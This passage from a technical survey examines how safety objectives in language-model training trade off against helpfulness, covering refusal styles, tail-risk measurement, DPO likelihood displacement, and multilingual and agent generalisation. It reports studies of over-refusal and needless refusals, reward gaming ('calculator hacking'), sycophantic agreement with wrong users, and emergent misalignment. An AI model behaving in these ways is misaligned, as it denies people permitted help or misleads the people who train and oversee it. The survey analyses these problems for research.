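| Last tenth of pretraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
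| Short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

Two of the models lost 6 points on MMLU, far too much to be chance on a test of that size, though the paper describes the scores as largely consistent. The documents' message may not be the cause. Other researchers had tuned the original mixture of web text to do well on several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered the scores. The same project trained another model on a similar number of documents about misbehaving AI. Comparing its scores with these would help separate the effect of the message from the effect of synthetic text.

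Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had better results with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote harmful web pages as explanations of the harm, and added texts that teach moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. They also tagged unsafe passages, which let them steer the model away from generating similar text. The model scored about as well as an ordinary one on nine standard tests. After both models were trained further on school mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time against the safety-pretrained model, compared with 38.8 per cent against the ordinary one.

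Attacks succeeded more often against a model trained on only the safest pages (43.8 per cent) than against one trained on everything (38.8 per cent). Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs to have seen unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. This fits the idea of shared skills, since the same knowledge helps a model discuss a dangerous subject and handle it safely.

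The paper's introduction reports a modest increase in over-refusal, but its results section reports none. The test used 300 harmless requests. If 10 per cent of the outcomes changed between models, it would reliably detect only differences of about 5 percentage points or more.

### Bare refusals and safe alternatives

How much a safety objective harms other abilities also depends on what the preferred answers look like. If a pair consists of a harmful but informative answer and a bare refusal, safety training teaches the model to prefer the less helpful text. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem because their crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good response would be. A model could score very well on harmlessness by declining to answer. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training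 on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. Bai and colleagues also planned to have workers choose the best answer instead, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that researchers have since moved towards explanations and safer alternatives. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this changes. Three versions of Llama 3.2 3B answered a user who wanted to make a phishing website more effective. The helpfulness and harm models released with Safe RLHF scored the answers, and a higher harmlessness score means a safer answer.

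| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, offers guidance on collecting data legitimately | 11.81 | 12.31 |
| Refuses, warns of legal consequences | −5.06 | 18.50 |
| Refuses, asks whether the user needs anything else | −10.50 | 11.44 |

The answer with an alternative scores higher than the third answer on both measures. Compared with the second, it scores 16.9 points higher on helpfulness and 6.2 lower on harmlessness, so its weighted total is higher unless harmlessness counts more than 2.7 times as much as helpfulness. The two objectives still conflict somewhat, because the second answer scores highest on harmlessness. But the second and third answers are both bare refusals, and their harmlessness scores differ by 7.1 points, so the harm model's scores may partly reflect wording.

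Some developers remove every pair on which the objectives disagree. Vu and colleagues tested this with a method that treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate item to label, and selects the items whose labels are expected to change the model most. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward for all three models on all three datasets. However, only one of the datasets includes harmlessness, and the same reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores. On that dataset, 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs the method selected were conflicting. Some of these were two refusals with slightly different wording, which teach the model little. Others paired a response that gave out a private address with a refusal to give it, and a model has to learn from such cases.

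#### Rewarding a helpful refusal

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, changed the reward itself for OpenAI's GPT-5. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness $h$ and for safety $s$, and multiply:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Multiplying the scores works even for requests that the model should refuse, because Yuan and colleagues count clear explanations and safe alternatives as helpful. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.1, a refusal with a useful alternative might get 0.6, and a clearly unsafe answer gets 0. If the scores were added instead, the bare refusal would get 1.1, slightly more than a fully helpful but unsafe answer.

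Yuan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary refusal training, using two models whose training was otherwise the same. Human reviewers read answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the other's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. Automated grading found that the new model gave unsafe answers to malicious requests in this category slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were less severe. Both models had safety training, so the experiment shows that one safety objective can reduce helpfulness much less than another, but it doesn't show that either avoids reducing it.

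For reasoning models, the effect of safety training on reasoning ability also depends on whether the safety examples contain reasoning and which model wrote them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on direct refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent, while another safety dataset cut it to 40.7. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), removing the reasoning from the safety examples made a small Qwen model slightly safer but lowered its reasoning score from 44 to 42 per cent. Training a larger Qwen model on examples written by a different model of similar size lowered its reasoning score by 22.6 points.

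### Isolating the effect of the safety term

A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that training on the preferences of judges who favored helpful answers and ignored harmlessness would probably produce a model at least as capable. The essay's authors replied that some methods inherently improve both safety and capability, and gave preference training as the best example. This does not answer the objection, which was about adding harmlessness to preference training, not preference training as a whole. Another reader pointed out that even if safety research usually improves capability, a safe AI system could still be harder to build than a dangerous one.

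An experiment to settle the matter would start from one model and train it in four ways, with equal compute and equally careful tuning:

- on the primary objective alone;
- with added safety data that offer alternatives;
- with the same safety prompts but bare refusals as the preferred answers;
- with added neutral data, similar to the safety data in length, style and source but with no bearing on safety.

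The difference between the second run and the first is the effect of adding the safety objective. Bai and colleagues trained a similar pair, one model on helpfulness data alone and one on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the second model as significantly more harmless. The difference between the second run and the fourth shows how much of any gain comes from the safety content itself, since extra practice at following instructions would help both runs. The difference between the second run and the third is the effect of offering alternatives.

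Two further checks would help to identify the mechanism. If a stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping produces the same gain in the first run, the safety objective was probably acting as a regulariser. If the gain disappears when the test prompts include worked examples, as it did for Bai and colleagues' largest models, the model probably learned how to present its answers rather than how to solve harder problems.

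## Rare and extreme outputs

Even with the right control, researchers who compare only average scores can miss how a safety objective changes a model's worst outputs. Suppose 1 per cent of model A's answers have a harm score of 1, 0.01 per cent of model B's answers have a harm score of 50, and all their other answers are harmless. Average harm is 0.01 for A and 0.005 for B. Turning A into B would halve the average harm and make harmful answers a hundred times rarer, but the worst answers would be fifty times as harmful.

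Two measures describe the tail of a distribution, meaning its extreme end. The quantile $Q(q)$ is the level of harm that a share $q$ of answers do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon = \frac{1}{\epsilon} \int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} Q(q)\, dq$$

The table gives both measures for the two models.

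| Worst share of cases | Quantile where that share begins, A / B | CVaR, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0.005 |
| 10% | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 / 0 | 1 / 5 |
| 0.005% | 1 / 50 | 1 / 50 |

B is worse by CVaR only if the developer looks at less than the worst 0.5 per cent of cases. B still looks better by the quantile at 0.1 per cent, because the quantile is the harm at the edge of the tail and doesn't reflect how bad the answers beyond it are.

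### Why a limit on average harm allows this

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score, so B meets any limit that A meets. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) points out that good answers can offset bad ones under such a limit. If the limit is −3, a model that gives 99 answers scoring −4 and one scoring 90 meets it, because the average is −3.06.

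The limit does not favour this outcome. An answer with harm 50 raises the average fifty times as much as one with harm 1, so training will penalise it heavily whenever it is sampled. But at B's rate, a run that samples 20,000 answers will produce only about two such answers.

Harm scores learned from comparisons may also understate extreme harm. If judges consider one answer worse than another 99 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the two answers' scores 4.6 apart, whether the worse answer is twice as harmful or a million times as harmful.

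### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails at a rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that answers 3,000 prompts without a failure could still fail 0.1 per cent of the time, or 1,000 times in a million responses. On a test of this size, model A would fail about 30 times, while model B would have a 74 per cent chance of never failing.

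Comparing two models takes far more data. If a safety objective doubled the rate of severe failures from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, a developer would need about 235,000 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

Large developers can run tests on this scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and found it in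 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 conversations without that misbehaviour, by the $3/n$ rule. A chatbot that passed this test could still misbehave about 30,000 times in a billion answers.

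### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

A model samples its answers, so one safe answer to a request doesn't mean the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

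| Model | One answer, temperature 0 | 10,000 answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of these failures could be mistakes by the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the model never failed. But Olmo's figure would then also have been at least 63 per cent, and it was lower. Unless the judge makes far more mistakes on some models than on others, most of the failures it found in the Llama models are probably real.

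To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that is harmful more often, then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. An answer that is a thousand times as likely under the altered model gets a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The estimates also depended heavily on the wording of a request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised Llama 3.1 8B's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent.

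Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to untested requests. They estimate each test request's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and fit a curve to the ten highest. In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability among $n$ requests shrinks towards zero as a power of $n$. For example, if the highest probability is 1 in a million among 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000, its logarithm halves with each hundredfold increase in requests, so the forecast for a million requests is about 3 per cent. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

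They did not test what happens when users' requests differ in kind from the test requests. The method could also miss a failure like B's. If only one request in 10,000 triggers it, and other requests do not come close to triggering it, a sample of 900 will probably contain no sign of it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models write overlong or repetitive answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might take four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the method searches near the most extreme prompts found so far. The probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts, so they are useful for comparing models but do not predict rates in real use.

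### The least helpful answers

Safety training can also make the least helpful answers worse without changing average helpfulness. Suppose every answer scores 4 out of 5 before safety training. Afterwards, 80 per cent still score 4, 15 per cent score 5, and 5 per cent are needless refusals that score 1. The overall average is still 4, but the average for the worst 5 per cent has fallen from 4 to 1.

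Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, sampled up to 64 answers per prompt from a base model and looked at the distribution of helpfulness scores. On safety prompts from the Safe RLHF data, over 30 per cent of the answers received the lowest score, and taking more samples did not improve the distribution. They conclude that the prompts limit how helpful a safe answer can be. But they told the judge to ignore whether an answer was dangerous or illegal, and to give the lowest score to answers with no useful information. A proper refusal to help with a crime would probably get that score, so many of these answers may not need improving.

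A separate experiment used DPO to train a version of Llama 3 on safety prompts from Safe RLHF and helpfulness prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The ranges in the table cover training pairs chosen from 16, 32 or 64 sampled answers. The harmlessness figures come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the helpfulness win rates come from AlpacaEval.

| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
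|---|---|---|
| None added | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| Safety only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| One after the other | 97.5–99.8 | 34.4–46.4 |
| Both at once | 99.4–99.6 | 53.0–54.4 |

Training on both objectives at once made the model more helpful than it was at the start, but its win rate was about 14 points lower than with helpfulness training alone. A win rate cannot show whether this loss came from a few terrible answers or many slightly worse ones.

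Their remedy, MORA, combines a harmful request and an unrelated harmless one in a single message, so a good answer can refuse the first and help with the second. A language model writes four versions of each message, and the model in training answers each version eight times. MORA discards versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. It then picks the remaining version with the largest reward gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as a DPO pair.

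Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these prompts and took their helpfulness data from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The model gave harmless answers 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for ordinary DPO on mixed data, and its win rate was 79.1 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent. Safety data can therefore coexist with higher average helpfulness. The limit on purely harmful requests remains, because they have no harmless part to help with.

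### Training on the worst cases

Developers can also target the tail during training by optimising CVaR instead of the average. Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, old models, to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. They began with all the sampled answers, so that the model could learn what a good answer looks like, then gradually narrowed the training to the worst-scoring ones. These models did better than models given ordinary preference training across all prompts, and especially on the most negative or toxic ones. Such prompts are common enough to sample, unlike the rare failures of model B. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this method.

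*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared Safe RLHF with constraints on other parts of the harm distribution, using Qwen2.5 3B. The share of safe answers rose from 55 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 93 per cent with Safe RLHF and 97 per cent with a constraint on CVaR, the average harm score of the worst 10 per cent of answers. The CVaR version had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF overall but a lower one over the worst 10 per cent. It also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. A constraint on a single quantile worked less well and did not clearly improve on Safe RLHF even at that quantile.

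Safe RLHF and the CVaR version both made the worst 10 per cent of answers less harmful than the fine-tuned model's. The published differences imply that Safe RLHF's improvement was about 60 per cent as large as the CVaR version's.

These constraints would not necessarily prevent a failure like B's. They add up the improvements over a reference model at each quantile and ignore any quantile that gets worse. With A as the reference and all quantiles weighted equally, B would count as an improvement of 0.0099, although its average harm is only 0.005 lower. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the ignored part to be zero, and say that it typically approaches zero by the end of training. The worst 10 per cent of answers is also too broad a tail to reveal the failure, because B looks safer than A at that level. If the tail were the worst 0.01 per cent instead, a batch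 would need 100,000 answers to include ten from it.

### Rare errors in the reward

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a model, but it may not prevent rare, extreme outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as an answer's true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The paper proves that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward whose KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

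Such a model behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose it raises the total probability of answers with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, and the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(\text{reward} > t)}$$

With $c = 10$, a heavy-tailed original probability of $1/t^2$ gives a divergence of 0.09 at $t = 1{,}000$ and only 0.00016 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. A light-tailed original probability of $e^{-t}$ gives a divergence of about 10 at both values of $t$. When the enormous rewards are errors, the model can score far higher than the reference model without being any better.

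Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found the models' rewards consistent with light tails. They also think training is more likely to reach a different solution, and note that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

Their theorem does not involve a safety objective, but subtracting a learned harm score from the helpfulness reward adds that score's errors to the combined reward. If the harm score is occasionally far too low, the combined reward could be heavy-tailed even when the helpfulness reward is not. Scores limited to between 0 and 1, like those in OpenAI's safe-completion training, avoid this.

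### Evidence that safety training worsens the tail

None of these studies shows an added safety objective making rare outputs worse. The possibility rests on theory, and the results for Safe RLHF on the worst 10 per cent of answers suggest the opposite. Angell and colleagues tested models only after safety training, and Williams and colleagues compared releases that differ in many ways, so neither study isolates the effect of a safety objective.

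A direct test would compare two models that differ only in the safety objective. Importance sampling could estimate how likely each is to give a harmful answer to the same requests. Judges would also need to grade the severity of the harmful answers, since a count alone would favour the model that fails less often, even if its failures are worse.

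## Inputs unlike the training data

Developers compute safety losses and KL penalties on the prompts in their training data. Two models that behave identically on these prompts get the same loss and penalty, however much they differ on other prompts. How a model generalises therefore determines its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that was absent or very rare in the training data.

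Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request are $-4 + au + bv$, where $u$ is 1 if the request contains a violent word and $v$ is 1 if its purpose is harmful, and both are 0 otherwise. In the training data, every harmful request contains a violent word and no harmless one does. Any model with $a + b = 8$ then refuses 98 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The table shows how often these models refuse the two kinds of request missing from the data, which are harmless requests with a violent word and harmful requests without one.

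| $a$ and $b$ | Harmful, no violent word | Harmless, violent word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 and 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 and 0 | 2 | 98 |

All three rows have the same training loss and KL penalty. Gradient descent from $a = b = 0$ raises $a$ and $b$ equally and ends in the middle row, where the model answers half of the new harmful requests and refuses half of the new harmless ones.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a more reassuring result for linear reward models. With $n$ training prompts, the gap between performance on those prompts and on new ones shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the data satisfy a "feature coverage" condition. Such conditions usually require each relevant feature to vary separately, which $u$ and $v$ never do in the example. Such bounds also normally apply only to new prompts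 from the same source as the training prompts.

Users may bring a new topic, write in another language, hold a much longer conversation, or ask a model trained on chat to use software tools. In each case the safety gain may not carry over, and the model may show a loss of capability that did not appear on familiar prompts, as happened with one of the agents that Hu, Jing and colleagues trained with GRPO.

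### How DPO can favour a third answer

DPO's loss uses only two answers to each prompt, so every other answer is outside the training data, even if the prompt is in it. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen while both become less likely. The probability they lose must then go to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answers' probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

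Suppose a model can only answer a prompt with No, Never or Yes. It computes a number $h$ from the prompt, and each answer's score is a constant plus $h$ times a weight, which is 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes. A higher $h$ therefore makes refusal firmer. If the developer prefers No to Never, the difference between their scores contains $-h$, so DPO lowers $h$. This lowers the score of Never most, but it also lowers the score of No and raises the score of Yes. If the developer prefers No to Yes, the difference contains $+2h$, so DPO raises $h$. The table shows the probabilities in per cent after each kind of training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred answer to the rejected one by 2.

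| Training | No | Never | Yes | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Prefer No to Never | 12.8 | 0.2 | 87.0 | 1.64 |
| Prefer No to Yes | 73.7 | 25.0 | 1.2 | 0.14 |

The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows. The probability of No falls in both, but in the last row it shifts to another refusal, which is harmless. A KL penalty over all three answers would heavily penalize the middle row, whereas DPO's loss does not reflect the rise of Yes. The displacement happens because all the scores depend on $h$. If the model could adjust each answer's score separately, training on this one pair would raise No and lower Never.

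Preference training can also make real models less likely to give the preferred answer. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to as little as 1 per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

For longer answers, they derived a measure of how similar the two answers in a pair look to the model. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

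$$\mathrm{CHES} = s^+ \cdot s^- - \|s^+\|^2$$

Pairs with high scores should cause the most displacement. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of wording differences between the two answers in a pair did not predict the effect.

#### The fall in Llama's refusal rate

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more often. They sampled two answers from the model to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and labelled a refusal as better than an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they were similar in the way that "No" and "Never" are.

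After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4 per cent of the training prompts, down from 74.4, and Gemma 2B refused 54.8 per cent, down from 80.5. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts, so the damage did not depend on unfamiliar prompts. The training had no helpfulness objective, so the damage did not come from training the models to be more helpful.

The proposed remedy, training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering discards at least 85 per cent of the data, so it may be better to collect pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies. DPO on human-labelled answers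 from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

#### Later work on displacement

Researchers have not settled on a fix for displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue for methods like DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected answer that is already very unlikely.

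In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) penalise any change in the probability of either answer, up or down. They compared this method with DPO and with SafeDPO, a version of DPO that uses safety labels, starting from pretrained models of several families. DPO and SafeDPO both lowered the likelihood of preferred answers but made the models much safer. The models also over-refused more and answered ordinary requests less well. One possible reason for these results is that the training data, from a later version of the Safe RLHF dataset, more often paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, as in the last row of the table above, where the probability moves to a firmer refusal. Displacement can therefore damage safety or helpfulness, depending on the answer pairs.

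Suan avoided most of these drawbacks and was nearly as safe as DPO. But Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan, their own method, and ran the others with default settings, so some of Suan's advantage may come from tuning.

### New topics and tasks

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of preference training on unfamiliar inputs, reports encouraging results on quality. It compared preference-trained versions of LLaMA 7B, a model now long superseded, with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained one set of models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles too. The preference-trained model wrote better summaries of both, though all the models got worse on news by about the same amount. In tests of instruction-following, the preference-trained model's performance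 held up much better on requests with several steps that built on one another. When the instructions changed more mildly, scores fell by about the same amount with and without preference training.

Preference training made the model's summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the preference-trained model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A third measure, which counts contradictions between answers, showed no meaningful difference. An average quality score does not measure variety, but variety matters to someone who wants several story ideas, or who will sample many answers and pick the best. Picking the best of 16 samples from the supervised model gave better summaries than preference training did.

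Raising the KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, even though the penalty keeps the model close to the more varied supervised model. The experiment had no auxiliary safety objective, so it did not test whether adding one reduces variety further. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on different kinds of diversity, so a developer would need to measure variety after each stage.

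#### Six objectives on the same tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on narrow, harmless tasks such as school mathematics and tested them on questions far from those tasks. They compared six training objectives on up to 800,000 tokens. One test measured how often the model endorsed manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic statements. Llama 3.1 8B endorsed them more often after supervised training or DPO on at least 400,000 tokens. They found no significant change with a KL penalty or with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss. Most of the objectives left scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias largely stable, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the shift.

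A KL penalty on mathematics prompts can thus help preserve behaviour on unrelated questions. The evidence that it helps models resist misuse is weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that ORPO and the KL penalty substantially reduce vulnerability to attacks. But among the models trained on mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest average attack success rate of the six methods, at 11.5 per cent. Plain supervised training averaged 8.5 per cent, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two do not overlap. ORPO had the lowest average, 6.8 per cent. On the other three training tasks, the averages were all between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with intervals of nearly two points either side.

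ORPO reduced capability somewhat. After 800,000 tokens it reached 60.0 per cent accuracy on GSM8K with an attack success rate of 8.7 per cent, while inoculation prompting reached 73.5 per cent accuracy with an attack success rate of 9.3 per cent. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to being asked for it. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because ORPO and DPO also trained on unsafe answers as the rejected half of each pair.

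#### Safety data on a different topic

Developers can also compute the penalty on separate safety prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of using a small set of such prompts, in two settings where narrow training has broad side effects. In the first, they trained Qwen3 8B to give harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for any behaviour a developer wants only in one context, and tried to keep the model well behaved elsewhere. In the second, they trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. Whenever the user in these examples proposed an answer, it was correct and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine.

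Mixing about 300 examples of good behaviour into the medical data did not help, and slightly reduced good behaviour on other topics. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model learned the intended task less well. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better compromise, as did DPO, though every method involved a trade-off between the two goals. Gradient projection performed best in the mathematics setting, but the error bars over six training runs were wide.

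Azarbal and colleagues needed safety data about common divisors to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. Corrections on more distant topics did not work. In a simpler experiment, they taught a model to name a colour from a position and a trigger word, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word fell from 100 per cent to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else.

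*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to mixing in safety data. It recommends carefully selected examples, which greatly reduced broad misbehaviour while still letting the model learn its task. A KL penalty also reduced misbehaviour, but it prevented meaningful learning on the harder levels of an artificial task whose rules differed greatly from what the model would predict. It did not seem to impede learning on a more realistic task. The two sets of results are consistent if the choice of examples matters more than whether a developer mixes them in. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used a more diverse safety dataset.

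### Other languages

English test results can be a poor guide to safety in other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7 per cent of the translations. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0 per cent) than in translation (5.3 per cent).

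Whether safety training carries over to other languages seems to depend on the languages and the method. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, and that transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that English data improved safety in unseen languages when training changed only neurons that several languages share. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), training on four languages improved safety in six others without lowering general or reasoning performance, but safety remained inadequate in Swahili and Javanese for some models. Part of that shortfall came from the models' limited ability in those languages, because the evaluation counted unintelligible answers as safety failures.

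Neuwinger and colleagues trained four models on multilingual safety data and general instructions, first with supervised examples and then with DPO. The models' safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in those it included. The table gives percentages before and after both stages, and its first two columns cover all the test languages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
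|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 61.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 64.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 |

Here the safety gain spread widely, but three of the four models lost 5 to 8 points on MMLU, and all four lost about as much or more in mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions caused these losses, rather than the safety data. Training on the instructions alone would test this. The over-refusal figures are also uncertain, because human reviewers agreed with only 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels they checked.

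*Who Pays More for Safety?* reports a better-controlled experiment that compares the effect across languages. The researchers trained two versions of the Qwen3 8B base model on 60,000 multilingual instructions, then added 20,000 English safety examples for one and 20,000 ordinary multilingual examples for the other. A judge compared their answers to harmless requests that look sensitive. It preferred the version without safety data 57.9 per cent of the time in English, but only 41.6 per cent on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The safety version had seen less text in those four languages, which should have made it worse there, so its weaker results in English probably come from the safety data.

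The paper's main finding, however, is that safety training has worse side effects in languages other than English. The researchers compared released models with copies they had altered to remove the tendency to refuse. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the side effects were clearly worse in most other languages than in English, even where the safety gain was no larger. The developers of these models have not published their safety data, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

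### From chat to actions

An agent can do harm through actions such as sending an email or downloading software, which *AgentAlign* (2025) calls "write operations". A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may not have been trained to judge such actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which ordinary preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. It also argues that safety training on short exchanges does little to discourage bad behaviour over long ones.

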